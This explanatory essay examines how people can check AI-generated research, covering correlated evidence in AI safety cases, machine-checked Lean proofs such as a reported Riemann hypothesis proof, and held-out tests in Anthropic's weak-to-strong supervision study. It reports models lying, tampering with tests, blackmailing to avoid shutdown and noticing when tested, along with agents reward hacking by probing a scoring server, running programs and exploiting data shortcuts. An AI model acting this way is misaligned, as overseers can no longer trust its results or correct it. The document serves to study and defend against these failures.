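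### When sound results add up to a false conclusion

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it reports its own results and uncertainty correctly, because people may combine the papers as if their errors were unrelated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the "persona selection model", the theory that an AI assistant behaves much like a human character that training has selected. If the theory is false, all ten may lose their value together.

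Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that before reading the papers, people put the chance that a system is dangerous at 20%, so the odds of danger are 1 to 4. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds:

1/4 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024,

which is a chance of about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,000.

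Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on a false assumption that makes them uninformative. In that case they would report the same favourable results about a dangerous system as about a safe one. The odds become

1/4 × [0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1] ≈ 0.025,

and the chance of danger is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 0.1 in the brackets, which no further paper of the same kind can reduce. Together the ten papers are worth little more than three independent ones.

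| Evidence (illustrative) | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.024% |
| Ten papers with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption | 2.46% |
| One more paper that shares the assumption | 2.45% |
| A hundred papers that all share the assumption | 2.44% |
| The original ten, and one paper that does not share the assumption | 1.25% |
| The original ten, with the chance of a false assumption cut to 1% | 0.27% |

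One paper that avoids the assumption therefore lowers the risk far more than ninety papers that rely on it, and testing the assumption may be even better.

Complete agreement can even be a warning sign. Suppose that a sound paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is dangerous, so a favourable result is still two-to-one evidence of safety. Ten sound papers on a safe system would all be favourable only about 11% of the time. If the false assumption guarantees a favourable result, ten favourable papers out of ten make it more likely that the research rests on that assumption, and the chance of danger rises to about 11%.

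Small risks also accumulate over generations. If each of ten deployments independently carried a 2.5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance of releasing at least one would be about 22%.

The calculation is easy because it assumes that people know about the shared assumption and can estimate how likely it is to be false. In practice, they may not know about it. Two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal states are plainly connected, but papers may also be connected through the agents' training data or through biases the human reviewers share.

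Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the connection either. Suppose papers A and B each independently have a 50% chance of being wrong, and paper C is wrong if exactly one of them is wrong and right otherwise. Any two of the papers will then look unrelated, even though knowing whether two are wrong is enough to work out whether the third is.

Connections can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of *gradient hacking*, in which a model learns to influence its own training. Many papers might reasonably assume that current models cannot do this. Once a model can, all of those papers fail at once. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when analysts used data from years of mostly rising house prices to estimate how mortgage defaults would move together.

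An assessment that rested on a few decisive papers would be easier to put together. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which are decisive. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and these may help people account for the connections they know about. Debate between AI systems, and other methods that break a question into smaller parts, do not yet have a good way to combine answers that depend on one another.

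### Would people simply trust AI research less?

One reply is that if people know some AI research is bad but not which parts, they can give all of it less weight. The harm would then be slow progress, since people might give a million AI papers no more weight than a thousand human ones.

Discounting each paper separately is sensible, but it does not fix the error in the example. Suppose a cautious reader treats each of the ten papers as favouring safety by only 1.5 to one, but still combines them as if they were independent. The calculated chance of danger is then 0.43%, almost six times too low. With twenty papers it falls below 0.01%. Given enough papers, this reader can still reach almost any degree of confidence. The discount has to apply to the whole body of evidence, and people need some idea of what the papers have in common to get its size right.

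### Carlsmith's case that the work can be checked

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research with methods that already work in other fields. Some of it aims to improve a score, and a good deal of it resembles biology or physics, where people judge hypotheses by running experiments and checking the mathematics. He worries most about what he calls *conceptual* research, which people have to judge before any experiment or proof can settle it. His standard examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

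Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can test it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Experiments on AI models are in some respects easier than experiments in biology. Researchers can inspect everything inside a model, change it and rerun it at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore expects that people can automate this empirical work and still evaluate it reasonably well. They could then use large amounts of it to improve how they judge conceptual work.

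One of his proposals is to study how an agent's good behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. Better tools for reading a model's internal states could add evidence about whether it is trying to give a correct answer.

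Such evidence about the author can make up for some of what people cannot check in the work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably could not have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be very weak evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can rely on the step from level 2 to level 3. In their example, an agent learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the results of flawed tests. To find out whether the skill has carried over to designing experiments, people would need a way to grade the agent's designs, which they lack. A good enough theory of how models generalise would make grading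 unnecessary, but nobody has one yet.

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a system would seize power if it had the chance, but he points out that people often predict behaviour they have never observed. For example, before he hands his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob will not stab him with it.

The example shows that people can sometimes predict what will happen in an untested case. But besides Bob's past conduct, Carlsmith knows how other people behave when they hold knives, and Bob has had plenty of earlier chances to hurt someone. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could have taken power and did not. The prediction also assumes that Bob is not scheming, because if he were planning an attack, he would behave well until he had the knife. With AI, whether the system is scheming is the very question in dispute. Carlsmith accepts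 that systems may subvert the tests people give them, and regards detecting this as one of the main tasks for empirical research.

The two sides disagree less about the safety assessment itself than it first appears. Carlsmith grants that an adequate safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He also grants that a developer can try again after a failed training run but may not be able to after relying on a flawed safety case. His optimism therefore applies mostly to the ten papers and much less to the overall risk estimate drawn from them.

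Carlsmith also focuses on an earlier stage of AI development than Bowkis and colleagues do. He wants to reach agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and leave much of the remaining work to them. Bowkis and colleagues consider successive generations of AI, up to systems far more capable than people. Carlsmith's case is strongest for the early generations, when reviewers can still read the work and people are more likely to be able to reverse a mistake in deployment.

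### Science corrects itself, if it can survive its mistakes

Scientists have made progress despite believing in many things that turned out to be false, including the aether. If alignment researchers can do the same, an occasional wrong assessment need not be a disaster.

Bowkis and colleagues accept this record but say it depends on the field. Correction works well in physics, where researchers can readily test their ideas, and less well in psychology, where they often cannot test them with much confidence. A field can also become less reliable over time. And a wrong belief about a powerful AI system might prevent anyone from running the next experiment, which belief in the aether did not do.

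Correcting an error also requires people who do not share it. The reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* argued that the reliability of human science comes less from individual scientists' judgement than from the variety among scientists, because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If a field's research came from one model, or from a few closely related ones, the field would lose much of that variety.

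Alignment research does, however, get some safe feedback from present systems. Leike reports that several models released in early 2025 lied or tampered with tests, and that most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data aimed at such behaviour, and in its tests the rate fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. While working on Claude Opus 4.5, its researchers found a set of training data that made the model more likely to notice when it was being tested. After they removed the data, the model noticed tests less often and behaved better.

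This is ordinary scientific correction, and it worked because the models could not do irreversible harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that researchers can reliably test their solutions on systems weaker than people. Their claim holds for a narrower and more dangerous case, in which a system behaves well until it can escape correction. Leike calls the present situation alignment "on easy mode". A low rate of bad behaviour in today's tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave if it can detect that it is being tested.

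Critics can also find an error before it does harm. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the danger of AI research speeding up substantially before it is fully automated.

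METR showed that the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion was thin, not that the conclusion was false. Such a review needs no dangerous experiment, so it is a form of safe feedback that Bowkis and colleagues' argument does not rule out. It can protect people only if the reviewers see the evidence before the developer acts on it and do not share the assumptions of the people or agents who wrote the assessment.

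## Checking a proof that no one can read

A program that tests each step against fixed rules can check a proof without understanding the argument, and without the author's blind spots. Mathematicians turned to such a program when human review failed to settle the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales decided that only a machine could settle the question, and in January 2003 he announced a project to translate the proof into machine-checkable form. He finished it in August 2014.

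The result was a *formal proof*, which Hales (2026) defines in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take years to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the company's agents formalised that theorem in a little under two weeks, following Andrew Wiles's original argument. People now have to judge machine-checked proofs far more often, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a readable version that people could check instead.

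### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as his main reason for using it. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that people have already formalised in Lean. With Mathlib loaded, this line is a complete theorem with its proof:

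```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The *statement* lies between the first colon and `:=`. It means "there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0", and it depends on Mathlib's *definitions* of real numbers and division. The *proof code* follows `:=`. It gives 0 as the value of x and calls `simp`, which simplifies expressions, to confirm that 1/0 = 0.

Lean processes the proof in two stages. The *elaborator*, a large program with many shortcuts, expands the proof code into elementary steps. The *kernel*, a much smaller program, checks that each step follows from the rules. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, just as 5 is an object of the type "natural number". A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of the finished object and accepts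 the proof only if that type matches the statement. This check is the same whether a person, the elaborator or an AI system came up with the steps.

Lean accepts a theorem that some real number has a reciprocal of zero, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as 0. For a similar reason, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which include no negative numbers. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because theorems that would fail at zero, such as x/x = 1, include the condition that x is not zero. But a reader who assumes the usual meaning of division will misread what Lean has accepted.

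Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the opposite error in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard states it for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. His version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, but nobody can prove it.

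A mistake that makes a formal statement false wastes effort, because the statement can't be proved, while one that makes it too easy can produce an apparent success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system writes formal versions of 100 hard conjectures and gets ten wrong, making five false and five trivial. If it proves a tenth of the 90 correct versions and all five trivial ones, it will finish 14 proofs. Five of those 14, or about 36%, prove the wrong thing, even though only 10% of the formal statements were wrong.

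### Confirming the statement

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* puts it at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Andreas Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof: whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

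The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would give the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Mathlib's formal version is a single short statement about a function it calls `riemannZeta`. Take any complex number *s* at which that function is zero. If *s* is not 1, and does not equal −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then its real part is 1/2. The formula has *n* + 1 rather than *n* because *n* can be 0. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean must assign one. The definition thus takes account of both conventions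 that caused trouble in the toy examples.

The definition also depends on what `riemannZeta` means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of zeta to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. The paper came out the year before the proof, so nobody tailored the definition to suit the proof. According to Head Topics, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also checked whether the proof could yield other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test because those derivations would probably fail if the definition of zeta were faulty.

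Some statements are much harder to confirm. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate collection of formal statements, marks its Hodge entry as incomplete and not a valid target for a proof.

Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries in the list. He considers the completed proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against many errors, because a wrongly defined group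 would leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and a completed proof would not expose the mistake.

### Finding hidden assumptions

Every formal proof starts from *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. For example, after the line `axiom rh : RiemannHypothesis`, Lean would accept `rh` as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also accepts proofs that rely on `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof.

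The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, Mathlib rests on three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose a member of any non-empty collection. The third makes equivalent objects equal once a construction has grouped them. Any other entry in the list needs explaining. For instance, an extra entry appears when a proof leaves part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which means people have to trust more code.

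*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) records that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A condition written into a theorem does not appear in the list of axioms. Someone could prove "if this estimate about primes holds, then the Riemann hypothesis is true" from the standard axioms alone. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), includes two machine-checked results of this kind. They help readers see how the proof fits together, but neither establishes the Riemann hypothesis unless its condition is proved too. Alpöge's main theorem has no such condition, as anyone can confirm by reading its statement.

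### Compiling and replaying the proof

The checker should next compile the code, since the author's report that it compiles is only a claim. Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of its Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That was better than taking Anthropic's word, but a check is more independent when the author does not control the computer.

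The Riemann proof had such checks within two days. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors on the day of release. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from servers at the University of Waterloo. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, adds that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the finished proof. Sutherland also compared the Mathlib files byte by byte with the official versions. This rules out a doctored library, such as one that changed the definition of zeta to make the proof easier.

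A successful compilation still relies on Lean's kernel, which has had bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them in the kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being explicitly asked to.

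The usual safeguard is to replay the finished proof in kernels written by different people. Sutherland used three besides Lean's own. Nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, Breitner's new checker, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean checked the files one by one and accepted them all, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on computing steps. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, could not process one construction in the proof and returned no verdict, which is evidence neither for nor against the proof.

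### Keeping the code away from the check

Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so AI-generated code could in theory delete all of Buzzard's files. He therefore compiled Anthropic's code in a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Malicious code could also tamper with the check, for example by changing the output that a reviewer reads.

To prevent this, the checker can export the finished proof as plain data and pass only that data to the other kernels. The data contains no executable code, so a trick in the original files cannot reach the kernels. The exported Riemann proof takes up about 62 gigabytes.

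The checker must then confirm that the data proves the intended theorem. Members of the Lean community wrote a short *challenge* file, which states the hypothesis but leaves the proof blank. The file loads only Mathlib, not Alpöge's library. Two independent tools, comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that this statement matches the theorem in the exported proof. They would have caught an added condition, or a definition that looked like Mathlib's but differed from it.

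| Check | Sutherland, 20 November | Rubinstein, 21 November | Lean and Mathlib communities, 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Con-leche matched all five theorems to the challenge file | Published the five statements with explanations | Experts vetted the definition, and two tools matched it to the proof |
| Axioms | Three standard ones | Three standard ones | Not listed |
| Compilation | All 175,187 files | All 175,187 files | Dozens of people succeeded |
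| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted | Accepted | Not listed |
| Lean's kernel, on the export | Still running | Not run | Accepted |
| Nanoda | Accepted | Accepted | Not named, but "several independent checkers" accepted |
| Con-leche | Accepted | Not run | Accepted |
| Lean4lean | Accepted | Not run | Not named |

Reports differ on whether Lean's own kernel had finished, partly because it had two checks to run. It had accepted every file by the evening of 20 November, but checking the whole export on a single processor thread took much longer. The Lean and Mathlib communities counted the second check as complete on 21 November, but according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, Sutherland's run was still going the next day. Someone else may have finished the full check first, or the communities may have counted the file-by-file check.

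The difference mattered less after 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that comparator confirmed the statements and that all six kernels he used, including two versions of Lean's own, accepted the proof. The run took five hours. He could not use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland used it and got the same result.

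### What the Riemann proof covers, and what it leaves to trust

Some headlines refer to the "generalised Riemann hypothesis". Alpöge's theorem covers one generalisation, to all *Dirichlet L-functions*. These are like the zeta function, but with the terms of the sum multiplied by a repeating pattern of weights. Mathematicians use them to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is four more than the last. Mathematicians also use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for similar conjectures about wider families of functions, which the proof does not settle.

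Understanding AI reports that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but it assumes that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, which no kernel can check. That assumption is very safe here because the statement is short and comes from a library that experts had already examined.

Programmers working separately in different languages are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, but all these kernels apply Lean's logic. If the logic itself allowed a proof of a false statement, every kernel could accept it.

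Con-leche addresses this weakness. It comes with a formal proof that, if ordinary set theory is sound, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so they have to trust little that is new. However, con-leche is built with Lean, so it also depends on Lean's compiler having translated it correctly. Nanoda does not depend on that compiler when it runs. For an error to get past both checkers, nanoda would have to miss it because of a problem with Lean's logic, and con-leche because of a different problem.

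Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude had also helped to find the proof, and Breitner had used it to build an abandoned predecessor of con-leche. Claude's involvement would be a serious weakness if the only evidence were an agent's report that everything had passed, but Sutherland published his logs, the exported proof and a digital fingerprint of each file. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can therefore repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes without using Claude.

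Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being amiss was "approximately zero", according to Xataka. The checks support his confidence. A proof by a different method would add some evidence that does not depend on Lean. Mathematicians are still working through one candidate, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

### When the paper and the code differ

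Most formal proofs come with a paper, and readers assume that the code proves what the paper claims. The checker has to compare the two, starting with the main theorem and then the steps on which the paper's argument depends. Alpöge published no such paper. Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but he says plainly that it leaves the central inequality unproved and reduces it to 13 further hypotheses. Following the guide is therefore not enough to check the theorem, though a gap in the guide does not imply a gap in the Lean proof.

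OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows why it matters to compare Lean code with the paper it accompanies. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the famous problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 and had stated its results fully in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Hales lists a blowup result for a fluid under an outside force among formalised theorems. Anders Hansen's team later found that OpenAI's Lean code and its paper do not match.

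If the formal theorem is weaker than the one in the paper, the paper's main claim has not been checked by machine. If the theorems agree but the arguments differ, the result may be true while the published argument is wrong. In both cases the kernel can accept the code, because it doesn't check the paper. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have since announced a stronger solution. If it holds up, it would make OpenAI's conclusion less doubtful, but it would not fix OpenAI's paper.

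In October OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. Some sources count 722 and others 719. Buzzard says there were originally 722 and that three have since been retracted because of a sign error, so 719 is probably the number left.

All three retracted papers lacked Lean code, but three cases are too few to show that formal checking kept such errors out of the papers with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, which leaves 432 without. If retractions had nothing to do with Lean, all three would still come from the 432 about 21% of the time. If the three papers share one mistake, they are even weaker evidence.

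Having Lean code also does not mean that a paper's main theorem has been checked. For around 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code does not even state that theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and he suspects that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. He has no reason to think the remaining code would fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had applied them systematically to the collection.

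Outsiders can do none of this when there is no code or paper to examine. A 1,147-page proof concerning the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for theories of the forces between particles, remains withheld. Its length is not evidence for or against it. Buckmaster handled an unfinished check differently in September, when he released three results that had passed in Lean and held back a fourth, about a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its verification had not finished. He mentioned the fourth but made clear that it was unconfirmed.

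### What a machine-checked proof cannot settle

A kernel can establish that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people have to decide whether those are the right definitions. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks for a formal proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this requirement. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input, and checking the proof with more kernels would not reveal the omission.

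Mathematicians have long worked with the definitions behind the Riemann hypothesis, and an error in them would conflict with many known results. New definitions have not been tested in this way. A theorem that an AI system is "honest" would only be as useful as the formal definition of honesty, and a system could satisfy that definition while misleading people in a way that the people who wrote the definition had not considered.

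Poor definitions can also spread. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. If later results build on a badly chosen definition, each can pass the kernel's check and still be about the wrong thing.

A proof also cannot show that its assumptions hold in the physical world. The Kepler theorem is about perfect, rigid spheres in unlimited space, but oranges are uneven and squash under weight. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. If the equations allow a speed to become infinite, they no longer describe water well at that point, because no real flow can be infinitely fast. Someone has to measure a real fluid to find out how closely it follows the equations.

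## Checking a finding by its results

People can often test a finding without following the reasoning behind it, by applying the method to new cases and counting how often it works. A researcher who has seen the cases can fit the method to them, deliberately or not, so a *held-out test* uses data or problems that the researcher, human or AI, could not use during development.

Suppose a method gives the right answer in 160 of 200 held-out cases, or 80%. If those cases are a random sample of the ones people care about, the method's true success rate is probably within about six points of 80%. People can draw this conclusion without knowing why the method works. But the margin applies only to cases of the same kind. To use the method on a larger model or on next year's data, people need either another test or a good explanation of why it should carry over.

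### Weak teachers and strong students

Anthropic's April study shows both the strength of such tests and how they go wrong. Its agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, a problem that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Developers train current models partly by having people rate their answers. That will work badly if a model writes, say, a million lines of code too complex for the raters to tell whether it is safe. Burns and colleagues proposed studying the problem with existing models, using a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the system that the rater cannot fully judge.

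The experiment involves three models. The weak teacher is a small model trained on correct answers. It labels a new set of examples, making some mistakes, and a strong student learns from those labels. A copy of the strong model learns from correct answers instead, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

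If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 64.6% scores 0.23 and a student at 79.4% scores 0.97. A student that copied its teacher exactly, mistakes included, would score 0. The score is relative, so a student at 0.97 may still get about a fifth of its answers wrong. It also magnifies noise when the gap between teacher and ceiling is narrow. In this example, one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.05.

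In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers. Results were much worse at predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer. The researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but they left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

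These methods are meant to work without correct answers, but researchers need correct answers to test them, so they choose tasks that people can grade. They would have to assume that a method still works for a system whose work nobody can grade, and Burns and colleagues give reasons for caution. A small model's mistakes may differ from a person's. Large models have also read a lot of human-level work, so human-level skill may be easier to draw out of them than superhuman skill.

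### What Anthropic's agents achieved

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with a different and deliberately vague starting point. They shared their findings in a forum and sent predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned only a score. After 800 combined hours, their best method scored 0.97.

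The agents had more working time than the two researchers, and the researchers were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the agents made progress than that they are better researchers.

One of the agents' stranger methods scored 0.93, although part of its training doesn't depend on whether the student's answers are right. It shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders, because a good judge should prefer the same reply in either order. The method looks inside the strong model for a pattern that is consistent in this way, and gives more weight to training examples on which the pattern agrees with the weak teacher. After ordinary training on the weighted examples, it makes small random changes to the student and favours the ones that make the student's judgements more confident and more consistent between the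 two orders. It does all this from 16 random starting points and combines the results.

A specialist can follow each step, but the steps do not guarantee success. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer reply would be consistent but often wrong. The evidence that consistency helped on this task comes from the comparison with correct answers.

The agents never saw the correct answers to the test data used for the 0.97 result, but they received scores on that data throughout. Wen and colleagues accept that the test data had in effect become *validation data*, which researchers use to choose between methods. They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

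Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. It relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code. There was no sign of this failure in the chat results alone, but someone who understood the method could have predicted it.

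Anthropic also used its production training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4, which estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and corrects the doubtful ones. The method improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a version of one that had scored 0.78. If they are right, the study did not test the method behind the headline figure at production scale.

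Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the larger model's own judgements well enough. They tried only one idea, so the trial is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general. But the 0.97 still comes from only two small models on one kind of task.

### How the agents raised their scores without solving the problem

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues found four kinds. Some agents discovered shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In programming, an agent grouped solutions by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

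Agents also ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the answers. Running a program is a sensible way to check it, but it bypasses both the teacher and the student, so the resulting high score is no evidence about weak-to-strong supervision.

Agents learned some correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. They also trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the version the server scored highest and used it to train the next.

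Choosing the luckiest run can inflate a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chance typically moves a student's measured accuracy up or down by one point. The best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 points above the average. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, picking that run adds about 0.125 to the score, and none of the gain will carry over to new data.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

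A common defence is to test a method on data that differ from the data used to develop it. Wen and colleagues did this with problems from a mathematics competition and with harder programming problems, but some shortcuts still worked, probably because the problems changed while the way of assembling the solutions stayed the same. If the most common answer is usually right in both collections, a method that picks it will pass both tests.

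The test data therefore have to differ in whatever respect a shortcut exploits, which is hard to arrange when nobody has foreseen the shortcut. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets and testing them on new ones. Anthropic wants people to inspect the methods as well as the results. A checker who ignores how a method works may accept one that solves a different problem.

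### Hiding the final test

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up with stronger precautions, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

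For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five public benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents submitted trained models, and a separate evaluator tested them without showing the agents any examples. The evaluator also kept one benchmark entirely secret from the agents, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

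Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and a monitoring model rejected any method whose code did not match the description. This is a useful precaution because a results-based test evaluates the code that ran and does not check whether the paper describes it accurately. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of automated research, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that AI-generated code can run and still implement the wrong algorithm.

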